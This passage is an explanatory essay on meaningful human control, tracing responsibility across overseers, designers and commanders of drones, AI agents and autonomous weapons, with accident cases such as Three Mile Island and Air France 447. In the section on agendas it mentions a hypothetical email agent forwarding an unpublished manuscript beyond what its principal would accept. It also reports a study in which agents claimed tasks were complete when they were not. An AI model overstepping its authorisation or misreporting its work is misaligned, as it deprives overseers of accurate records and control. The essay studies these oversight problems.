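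Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see from his window that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so his way of deciding does not respond to a reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the way of deciding is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people who act through machines. They argue that if an autonomous system is part of how people carry out their decisions, it should pass similar tests, called tracking and tracing.

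A system *tracks* a fact if it would respond differently were the fact different. They take this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that a person is in the garden. The drone's software tracks P if

- were P true, the software would report a person, and
- were P false, it would not.

The word "would" matters because a system can have a good record without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, seemingly without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, drone 14's software may have passed all its tests by detecting upright shapes, because everyone in the test gardens was standing up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, since no real system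 gets every case right.

The system must also track people's moral reasons. If the city decides that drones should not fly low over playgrounds, the drones have to stop doing so. The reasons can belong to the operator, designers, lawmakers or anyone else whose reasons are relevant. This flexibility is useful, but people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, so two people who accept the theory can still dispute whether a particular drone is under control.

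*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap in an imagined case where nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the moral decisions are the commanders' business, while the commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon. The drone company could face the same gap if the provider's engineers knew about the blankets and the deployer's managers did not.

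That verdict may be too generous to the programmers. People who know that a weapon fails in certain conditions can surely understand that others will blame them for keeping quiet, which is all the condition, as worded, requires. But the example does show that an organisation can have all the knowledge it needs to prevent a harm and still fail to prevent it, because nobody with that knowledge sees the harm as their concern.

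Van den Hoven also argues that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. So an overseer who never tested her hold button might be responsible for the injury after all, even though pressing it would not have prevented it. That depends on whether her employer let her test the button and what would have happened to her if she had refused to start the shift.

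Later work classifies reasons by their distance from the action. Baum and colleagues summarise a 2020 paper in which Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio separate *proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from *distal* ones, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might slow, merge and give way when it should but still drive in a style that doesn't fit the plan. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, attributes proximal reasons to drivers and distal values and norms to society. Designers and regulators can also exercise control from a distance by updating the system or the rules for it.

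The overseer acts almost entirely on proximal reasons. She can hold drone 14, but she cannot keep the fleet away from a hospital at night by holding one drone after another. That takes a rule covering every flight, and whoever sets the rule has control that the overseer lacks, however closely she watches.

Researchers disagree about whether the reasons a system tracks have to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) defines the concept as the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that a system must track *normative* reasons, the considerations that count for or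 against an action, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, the weapon seems not to be under meaningful human control, yet the commander is just as guilty. This suggests that blame depends mainly on tracing, and that tracking matters more for preventing harm.

### Control with no one watching

Suppose that at night the drone company delivers only to fenced landing pads, where a drone will not descend until the gate is shut. A safety manager has tested the sensors on people standing, crouching and lying under blankets. She knows where the sensors fail, has set the flight limits to match, and accepts that she will have to answer for any injury. Both conditions hold even though the control room is empty, because the drones still respond to the presence of people and to the company's reasons for avoiding them, and their behaviour can be traced to someone who understands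 it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same kind of redesign for roads, where separate lanes could keep vehicles that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists away from them.

The daytime service still delivers to gardens, and an overseer approves each descent. She gets a green light and two seconds to respond, and she has pressed "approve" four hundred times since the morning. Her approval depends on the light, so if the software misses a man on the lawn, she still sees green and approves the descent. She therefore adds nothing to the tracking. If nobody in either company understands what the light doesn't show, tracing fails too. The service is under less human control than the one with the empty control room, even though it has a human in the loop for every delivery.

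Writers on weapons reached a similar conclusion about the common requirement to keep an operator "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) calls this requirement too loose, because operators have little time, depend on what the system shows them, and tend to accept its proposals. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, makes the same point about systems that work far faster and on a far larger scale than humans can.

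Human oversight can still be useful. The night service can do without an overseer only because the fences and tests prevent most surprises. Private gardens contain paddling pools, trampolines and sleeping people, and no manager can test for everything. An attentive person with a camera and a working button may notice what the software misses there, and the whole arrangement then responds better to the facts because she is part of it.

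### Setting the rules for an AI agent in advance

AI agents pursue goals through many small steps, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of delegating to them. But reviewing only overall patterns afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues propose that the *principal*, the person for whom the agent acts, should write a *normative agenda* beforehand, inspect what the agent did, and revise the agenda accordingly.

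Their example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, answering routine ones, scheduling meetings and declining requests. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to the students she is supposed to supervise. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had some reason to see it, and confidential work circulates far more widely than she would accept. She could have reviewed any one of these actions and found nothing wrong. Each had a good proximal reason, but the agent failed to track her distal reasons, such as supervising her students and keeping unpublished work confidential.

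An agenda contains four kinds of material. Hers might include the following:

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and in what order of priority | Protect her research time without neglecting her students |
| Authorisation boundaries | What it may and may not do | Send no unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | A student's request counts for more than a journalist's |
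| Escalation triggers | When it must hand a decision back | Ask before declining the same student twice |

Baum and colleagues do not expect her to think of all this at the start. She may learn from the refusals that she had a commitment to her students which she never wrote down, and she can then add it to the agenda. Much of the agenda comes from her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and a member of an institution with rules on confidentiality. These roles also help with Veluwenkamp's worry that if a reason applies to everybody, we cannot work out who is responsible for a system from the fact that it tracks that reason. The reasons in her agenda apply to her in particular because she supervises these students.

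Baum and colleagues claim that this arrangement closes the responsibility gap. They argue that people have duties to guard against certain harms because of the roles they occupy, and that the agenda expresses what those roles require. For someone who delegates to an agent, they add, guarding against the harms consists in writing, inspecting and revising the agenda. So she meets her responsibility by carrying out the oversight, rather than acquiring it separately once the oversight is set up. If the manuscript reaches the wrong person, her responsibility depends on whether her agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected the results as carefully as the risks demanded, not on whether she foresaw or controlled that particular message.

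Who has to answer for the harm depends on what went wrong. If she forgot her students when writing the agenda, or never read the agent's records, the fault is hers and she may deserve blame. If the agenda ruled out sending manuscripts and the agent sent one anyway, the provider must answer. If everyone did their part and harm still resulted, she is not to blame, but she still owes an explanation under the strict moral answerability that Kiener defends. She and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

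This closes a narrower gap than the one Matthias described. Baum and colleagues say it guarantees that someone owes an account, but not that anyone is to blame, and they leave compensation to be settled separately. They also consider only a single human principal, setting aside cases where several people share the oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or the principal is an institution. The drone company is an institution in which several people share the oversight, so someone would still have to work out who writes its agenda and in which role.

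The claim that the overseer's duty requires only keeping an agenda is also more modest than it looks. Going through the motions does not count, and she must not deploy an agent she cannot genuinely oversee. With these qualifications the claim is hard to fault, but most of the difficulty now lies in deciding whether her oversight is genuine.

Baum and colleagues discuss an objection from moral luck, in which two principals write equally careful agendas that both omit a certain kind of request. One principal never receives such a request, while the other receives one in the first week and a student suffers as a result. Critics may then infer that her agenda was inadequate simply because it did not cover the request, and so treat bad luck as fault. Baum and colleagues reply that both principals are answerable whatever happens, but that whether the unlucky one deserves blame depends on what she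 could reasonably have anticipated. The distinction is sound, but it will be hard to maintain in practice because an omission in a written agenda is easy to find once someone knows what went wrong.

The other objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A company might produce them on schedule and satisfy its auditors without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal cannot prevent this, and argue only that it makes the pretence easier to detect. If there is an inspector, they can check whether the agenda gives reasons or merely lists rules, and whether anyone has looked for patterns in the agent's actions. The people the agent affects, such as the students, also need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it, which an agenda cannot provide.

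The technology may not be ready either. For the proposal to work, the principal must be able to state her reasons in a form the agent can follow, check the agent's record against them, and change them promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current systems do not really meet these demands. They cite a study of agents in live use which found, among other failures, that agents reported a task as complete when it was not. A principal who relied on such reports would be checking an inaccurate record. They conclude that people should delay deploying high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it.

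### Weapons and the commander who launches them

These ideas are particularly hard to apply to weapons, because the harm is often intended, the decisions are fast, and an enemy may be jamming the link. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which says that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

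The flexibility has a purpose, since a ship under missile attack may have no time for human approval. But a commander can exercise excellent judgment when launching a weapon and have no control over it a minute later. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, that commander is responsible for the launch and for the risks that a well-informed person would have foreseen, but not for failing to stop the weapon afterwards.

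Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views of what counts as sufficient human control over autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro and others think that a human must decide to start each individual attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon, and that they are clearly responsible if they send it into unsuitable circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding needed to trace an attack back to them.

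They quote a daunting list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- its ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision;
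- whether the staff could deactivate it at once;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over; and
- how well trained its operators are.

An official procedure can require a general to assess all of this even when the general lacks the ability to do so. The tracing condition therefore supports requiring training and honest information from manufacturers at least as strongly as it supports requiring a human to fire the weapon.

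Different kinds of control suit different uses. Calvert reports three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under *boxed* autonomy, a person confines the weapon to set limits. Under *denied* autonomy, a person controls all critical events. Under *supervised* autonomy, people monitor the weapon throughout and intervene when necessary. These resemble being over, in and on the loop, respectively. Calvert also reports Ekelhof's argument that armed forces distribute control across many decisions, so people far from the weapon can exercise some of it. This is realistic, but it brings back the danger that each person in the chain assumes someone else understood the risk.

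Under the doctrine of *command responsibility* in the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. This looks like a good model for overseers of autonomous systems, since it requires both control and the chance to know.

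However, the doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A weapon cannot commit one, because it has no criminal intent. If a human operator used the weapon unlawfully, the operator's commander can be held responsible under the doctrine. Otherwise prosecutors have to charge the commander with his or her own crime, such as ordering an attack while knowing that the weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians. The court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge for such a charge. So commanders who carelessly fail to learn what their troops are doing may be guilty of the troops' crimes, but they may be guilty of nothing if they carelessly fail to learn what a weapon will do, even though the two cases seem morally much alike.

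At the end of 2026, no treaty specifies how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. The main talks are held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome in a statement (ICRC, 2026) and, as Jurist reported,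 repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia objected, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should bind them. Until then, a court judging a commander's use of an autonomous weapon must work out from the general laws of war how much the commander should have understood before launching it.

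## Measuring how much of a decision is the overseer's own

Control over an autonomous system comes in degrees, so a court or a company may want to know how much an overseer contributed to a decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose calculating this from how well someone could predict the final decision knowing only the machine's part in the process. The overseer's share is zero if the prediction would be perfect and grows as the prediction gets worse.

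### Entropy and the responsibility score

The calculation uses *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so rare outcomes are more surprising than common ones. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes z:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has only about 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" will usually be right. A certain outcome has zero entropy.

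Now let Z be what the whole system, person included, ends up doing. Douer and Meyer define the person's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator is the average uncertainty that remains once you know everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. In the model, only the person can add further randomness, so this remaining uncertainty must come from them.

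Suppose that the drone software says "go" for half of all descents and "stop" for the other half, and that the overseer has the last word. She reverses 5 per cent of its verdicts at random. To someone who doesn't know the verdict, "go" and "stop" are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who does know it can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves

0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 ≈ 0.29 bits.

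Her score is therefore about 0.29. It would be about 0.08 if she reversed 1 per cent of the verdicts, and 0 if she reversed none. The score is much higher than the share of decisions she changes because even a few unpredictable reversals leave an observer unsure about every case.

### A weapon whose operator has the final say

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified model of a weapon that classifies whatever it detects as a target or as something that only resembles one. The operator then decides whether to engage. The weapon and the operator rely on different evidence, for example an electromagnetic signature and a visual one. The *sensitivity* of each is how well it can tell targets from everything else. Douer and Meyer assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the weapon is, and can overrule it every time. They calculated their results from this model.

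| Weapon's sensitivity relative to the operator's | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 1 |
| Equal, and both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, and both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

An operator with full authority over every shot may contribute almost nothing, because a rational person defers to a much better classifier. The scores change if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious different mistakes are. When the weapon is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator normally scores below 0.1. But if one of them demands evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does before calling something a target, the score rises to between 0.4 and 0.5, because the operator has reason to discount the weapon's classifications.

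The calculation also gives a human-in-the-loop and a human-on-the-loop the same score, because the model leaves out time. If the operator always decides before the weapon fires, it makes no difference whether they decide by pressing a button or by leaving it alone, but an operator who might be too slow is in a very different position.

Douer and Meyer conclude that "simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop" can be misleading and futile. That seems right, but a low score for the overseer's contribution is a poor excuse for the overseer. A general who always follows an excellent adviser would also score low, but could still have refused the advice.

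### Influence is not competence

The score depends only on how the person's decisions relate to the machine's, so it takes no account of whether the decisions are any good. Suppose that the drone software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. Five overseers would do as follows:

| What the overseer does | Score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 0 | 5% |
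| Reverses 5% of verdicts at random | 0.29 | 9.5% |
| Reverses exactly the 5% that are wrong | 0.29 | None |
| Reverses every verdict | 0 | 95% |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score. The perfect overseer ties with one who intervenes at random, and the one who reverses everything scores 0 because her decisions are entirely predictable from the software's. The perfect overseer's score also falls as the software improves. If the software is wrong once in a thousand descents, she scores about 0.01, even though the people in those gardens depend on her completely. If it happened to make no mistakes, she would score 0, the same as someone asleep at the desk. Unlike the sleeper, she would have caught a mistake, and what an overseer would do if the software erred is central to meaningful human control.

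Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found a case where people had high influence over decisions but judged poorly. Sixty students played factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items by judging the length of a rectangle with help from a red or green light. Some students had a hard version of the task and a light that was much more accurate than they were. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light, but they gave it too little weight, so their responsibility score was 0.46 when it should have been 0.12.

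This makes it hard to use the score as a standard. Douer and Meyer suggest it can measure how meaningful a person's involvement is, but a company can raise it by making the machine worse. Their second experiment included an equally sensitive light with a much lower threshold, which caught 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. For an inspector using this light, the ideal score is 0.73 rather than 0.12. A regulator who demanded a minimum score might get many false alarms. The score is more useful as a warning sign, since an overseer who scores 0 over thousands of varied and imperfect verdicts is probably not checking them.

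### Responsibility for a single accident

Resp(Z) is an average over many descents, but the man whom drone 14 injured wants to know about one. It also assumes the pattern stays the same over time, so it suits an overseer who is still learning or getting tired only over periods when her performance is stable. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, say nobody can calculate it for a single past event, because one event doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities. They mention the bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Its chief executive resigned, but if such systems often give false warnings, it's unclear whether that was justified.

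They propose two other measures for such cases. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares what she should have believed, given all the evidence, with what she would have believed from the machine's evidence alone and from her own alone. The second assesses how reasonable her action was, given what she should have believed.

In their example, an alarm goes off. The alarm alone would indicate a 72 per cent chance of a real problem, the person's own observations indicate only 1 per cent, and the two together indicate 8 per cent. She ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. Her share of the information is 79 per cent, so she had a great deal of influence on the decision. She did nothing wrong, though, because ignoring the alarm had the better expected payoff and was therefore fully reasonable.

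Having two numbers is an improvement, but both require probabilities that an investigator will rarely have. The reasonableness measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because it compares actions by the exponentials of their expected payoffs. If the best action is worth 10 points and another is worth 9, the second scores about 0.37. If we write the same payoffs as 1 and 0.9, it scores about 0.90.

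Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, starts from the single outcome instead. He proposes a definition that could apply to AI systems as well as people, and he takes it for granted that the agent controls their own action. An agent who does *a* is then responsible for an outcome *o* if they meet two conditions:

- *Causal*: *a* caused *o*.
- *Epistemic*: there was an alternative *b* such that, by the agent's own beliefs, either *o* was more likely given *a* than given *b*, or *o* was equally likely but *a* was more likely than *b* to be a cause of it.

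For causation, Beckers builds on the test of whether an action was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Applied along a chain of events, that test can give absurd results. Suppose one assassin holds fire and a second one then kills the victim. Had the first assassin fired, the victim would have collapsed and the second bullet would have missed, so the test counts *not* shooting as a cause of the death. Beckers therefore adds that an action is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. Here the route runs from the first assassin's choice to whether the first bullet hits, then to whether the second does, and finally to the death. Shooting would also have killed the victim by part of that route, without the second bullet, so holding fire does not count as a cause.

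The definition works well for overseers. If the overseer doesn't press a working hold button and the drone hits the man, her omission is a cause, because pressing the button would have stopped the descent. Her omission would not be a cause if the button were disconnected.

Under the epistemic condition, the chance of the outcome takes priority over the agent's chance of being a cause of it. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent. Because of the wiring, this lowers the chance that he is a cause of the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent, but he is plainly responsible. The chance of being a cause matters only when the agent's options make the outcome equally likely, as when each member of a firing squad knows that the others will shoot anyway.

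An overseer who accepts every verdict scores 0 on the entropy measure, but under Beckers's definition she is responsible for an injury if she could have held the drone and believed that this would make the injury even slightly less likely. This condition is very easy to meet, so his measure of the *degree* of responsibility matters more. It depends mainly on how much her action raised the chance of harm. The main term is about 0.3 if she thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the shape under the blanket was a person, and one in a million if she thought the chance was one in a million. Beckers treats blame as a further question, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what she would have had to give up to avoid it.

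Because the definition relies on the agent's own beliefs, a literal reading clears an overseer who was so complacent that the danger never occurred to her. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid this problem for AI systems by using the knowledge that a system ought to have. They consider software that decides cases itself when it is confident and refers the rest to a person. If a person working alone would have avoided the error, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the referral mechanism. If the person would have made the same error and the software did refer the case, they assign responsibility to the person. Holding the person responsible is fair if they were careless, but harsh if nobody could have got the case right.

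### Three ways to involve a person

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify systems by what a person has to do, rather than measuring the person's influence. They use a concept from the theory of computation, the *oracle machine*, which is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a human, who may well be wrong. A question is a *real query* if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, leaving aside the option of stopping the machine.

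They illustrate three set-ups with a program that plans a car journey:

- In *trivial monitoring*, there are no real queries. The driver enters a destination, and the program shows one route to accept or reject.
- In *endpoint action*, there is one real query, at the end. The program offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, there are several real queries, with no fixed limit. The driver says "I want to visit my sibling", and the program asks when, with whom and with what luggage, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. It may end up suggesting a train or a different day.

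"Trivial" here refers to computation. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety, and it may be all the drone overseer needs. A computationally trivial veto can still score 1 on the entropy measure. If the software always outputs "go" and the overseer stops one descent in a hundred for reasons of her own, all the variation in the outcome comes from her.

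It can be hard to tell which set-up a system uses. Answering twenty fixed yes-or-no questions looks like involved interaction, but it is equivalent to choosing once from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. People's behaviour can also turn one set-up into another. The German company SCHUFA sold credit scores to banks, which were supposed to make their own lending decisions. The EU's Court of Justice found that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that the scoring itself counted as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as endpoint action reverting to trivial monitoring. An entropy score near 0 would reveal this change, which the design documents would not show.

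### Does explanation make attribution harder?

Chiodo and colleagues claim an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it. Each real query exposes part of the program's working in a form people can understand, so involved interaction is the easiest set-up to explain. But each answer changes the next question, which changes how the driver thinks about the trip. If the driver ends up on a flooded road, even a full log may not show whose contribution was decisive, whereas the driver's part is obvious if they only accepted or rejected a single route.

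This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. The formal definitions only distinguish the set-ups, while the argument for the trade-off is separate and informal. Good records can also weaken the trade-off. An investigator who has the log and the same version of the software can change one answer, run the program again and see whether it still chooses the flooded road. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops this approach for systems that involve chance, by considering how the outcome would change if an agent had acted differently. Rerunning the program can't show how the driver would have answered new questions, though, and those answers might have been unexpected.

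Attribution is also harder than it looks in the simpler set-ups. A record that the driver accepted the route shows what the driver did, but not why the program proposed a flooded road, or whether the fault lay with the map, the software or the company that failed to update them. In Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018, which Chiodo and colleagues classify as trivial monitoring, the simple set-up made the driver's part easy to identify but did little to show anyone else's. They find failures in the software, the workflow, the interface, the driver's conduct and the law, and they object that liability fell on the driver alone.

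*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a perfect record of who contributed what is only evidence about accountability, and cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm. Responsibility depends partly on who had a duty to prevent the harm. If the drone company decides in advance who must check the map, who must test the software and who must watch the descent, it can ask its overseer more questions without making it much harder to say who failed.

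## The objection that oversight moves blame onto the nearest person

Even when a company has divided the duties clearly, people may not look for whoever failed in theirs. After an accident, the overseer is the easiest person to find. Her name is on the roster, and a recording shows what she did in the last few seconds. The decisions that left her only two seconds to respond may be years old, and several offices may have had a part in them. Critics argue that oversight can therefore make things worse:

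1. Overseers often lack the power, time or information to prevent the harm they are there to prevent.
2. When the harm happens, people blame the overseer anyway.
3. Blaming the overseer shields the people who designed and deployed the system, who had more control over it.
4. So appointing an overseer can leave responsibility worse distributed than it was before.

The first premise is true of the drone overseer whenever her hold button doesn't work or her alert lasts two seconds. The third premise is harder to establish because, as Kiener argued, two people can each be fully answerable for one crash. Blaming the overseer therefore does not in itself excuse the manufacturer. Something else must happen to shield it. For example, reporters may lose interest once they have a culprit, a prosecutor may charge one person and close the file, or a company may persuade a court that the overseer alone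 was at fault. We have to look at real accidents to find out whether these things happen.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave the objection its best-known image. The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the driver. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human in a highly automated system can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", and it can happen without anyone intending it. Elish thinks the term means more than "scapegoat", because the blame follows from the way people build, certify and report on such systems.

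In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues raise a related worry about software that recommends a treatment and leaves a doctor to accept or reject it. They argue that this can reduce the doctor to a "sense check" on the software but leave them legally answerable for the decision. The doctor becomes a *liability sink*, someone who absorbs liability for a recommendation without enough control over it or understanding of how the software reached it.

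These ideas overlap, but Elish writes mainly about public blame and leaves legal liability aside, whereas a liability sink is about who has to pay. A doctor whose insurer pays for a software error may keep their patients' respect, and pilots who died in a crash can be blamed for it without being liable for anything.

### Three Mile Island

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ran largely by itself. Water in one set of pipes carried heat from the reactor core to water in a second set, which made steam for the turbine. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the second set. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed.

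Workers had tested valves on the backup line two days earlier and left them closed, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve had also opened to release pressure and then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators, surrounded by alarms, thought the system had too much water when it had too little, and they shut down emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

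The operators turned a manageable fault into a serious accident because their instruments misled them. Elish points out that no gauge showed the level of cooling water directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. She also writes that nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but the president's commission on the accident found that two lights did, and that a maintenance tag covered one of them. The operators had a little more information than her account suggests, though hardly enough to make the situation clear.

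Before the shift began, the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. They had also told workers to test the valves and record the tests in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

Newspapers focused on the control room. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The commission described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. That may be true, but one could also say that the accident would never have started if the managers had stopped the reactor and repaired the pipe.

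### Air France 447

In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually. The Airbus also switched to a mode called *alternate law*, in which the software no longer stops pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

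One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick, and the nose rose. A recorded voice warned of a stall. A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the nose down, but he kept trying to climb. The other junior pilot tried to take over, and the senior pilot came back to the cockpit too late to work out what was happening. Just over four minutes after the sensors froze, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

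Unlike the overseer with a two-second alert, this crew had working controls and, for a while, enough height to recover. Yet other people's decisions had made the right action much harder to find:

- The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel that the other was pushing the opposite way.
- When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action set off the alarm.
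- Airbus knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace it, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.
- The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at flying by hand.

The French investigators listed equipment, training, the design of the warnings and the crew's responses among the causes. Elish found that American news reports led with the pilots, who had lost "cognitive control", and mentioned the sensors in later paragraphs.

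Her explanation involves certification as much as the press. Under the US rules she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it fails. No certificate covers the way crew and software interact, and if that interaction causes an accident, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. For decades, US law has also made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying.

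Elish relies mainly on headlines and accident reports, and she did not measure how readers divided the blame. Her two cases support the objection's second premise better than its third, because official investigators identified faults in design or management in both. Blaming the operators seems to have shielded other people from the public's attention more than from the investigators'.

Elish also gives a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, after technicians typed commands in a rapid sequence that its software mishandled. The press blamed the computer, and patients' lawyers sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could tell that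 something was wrong only when patients said they were in pain. Crumple zones therefore seem most likely to form after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator visibly did something or visibly failed to act.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, had all of these features. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as a human-on-the-loop, employed to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the public had seen video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and the local police chief had told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

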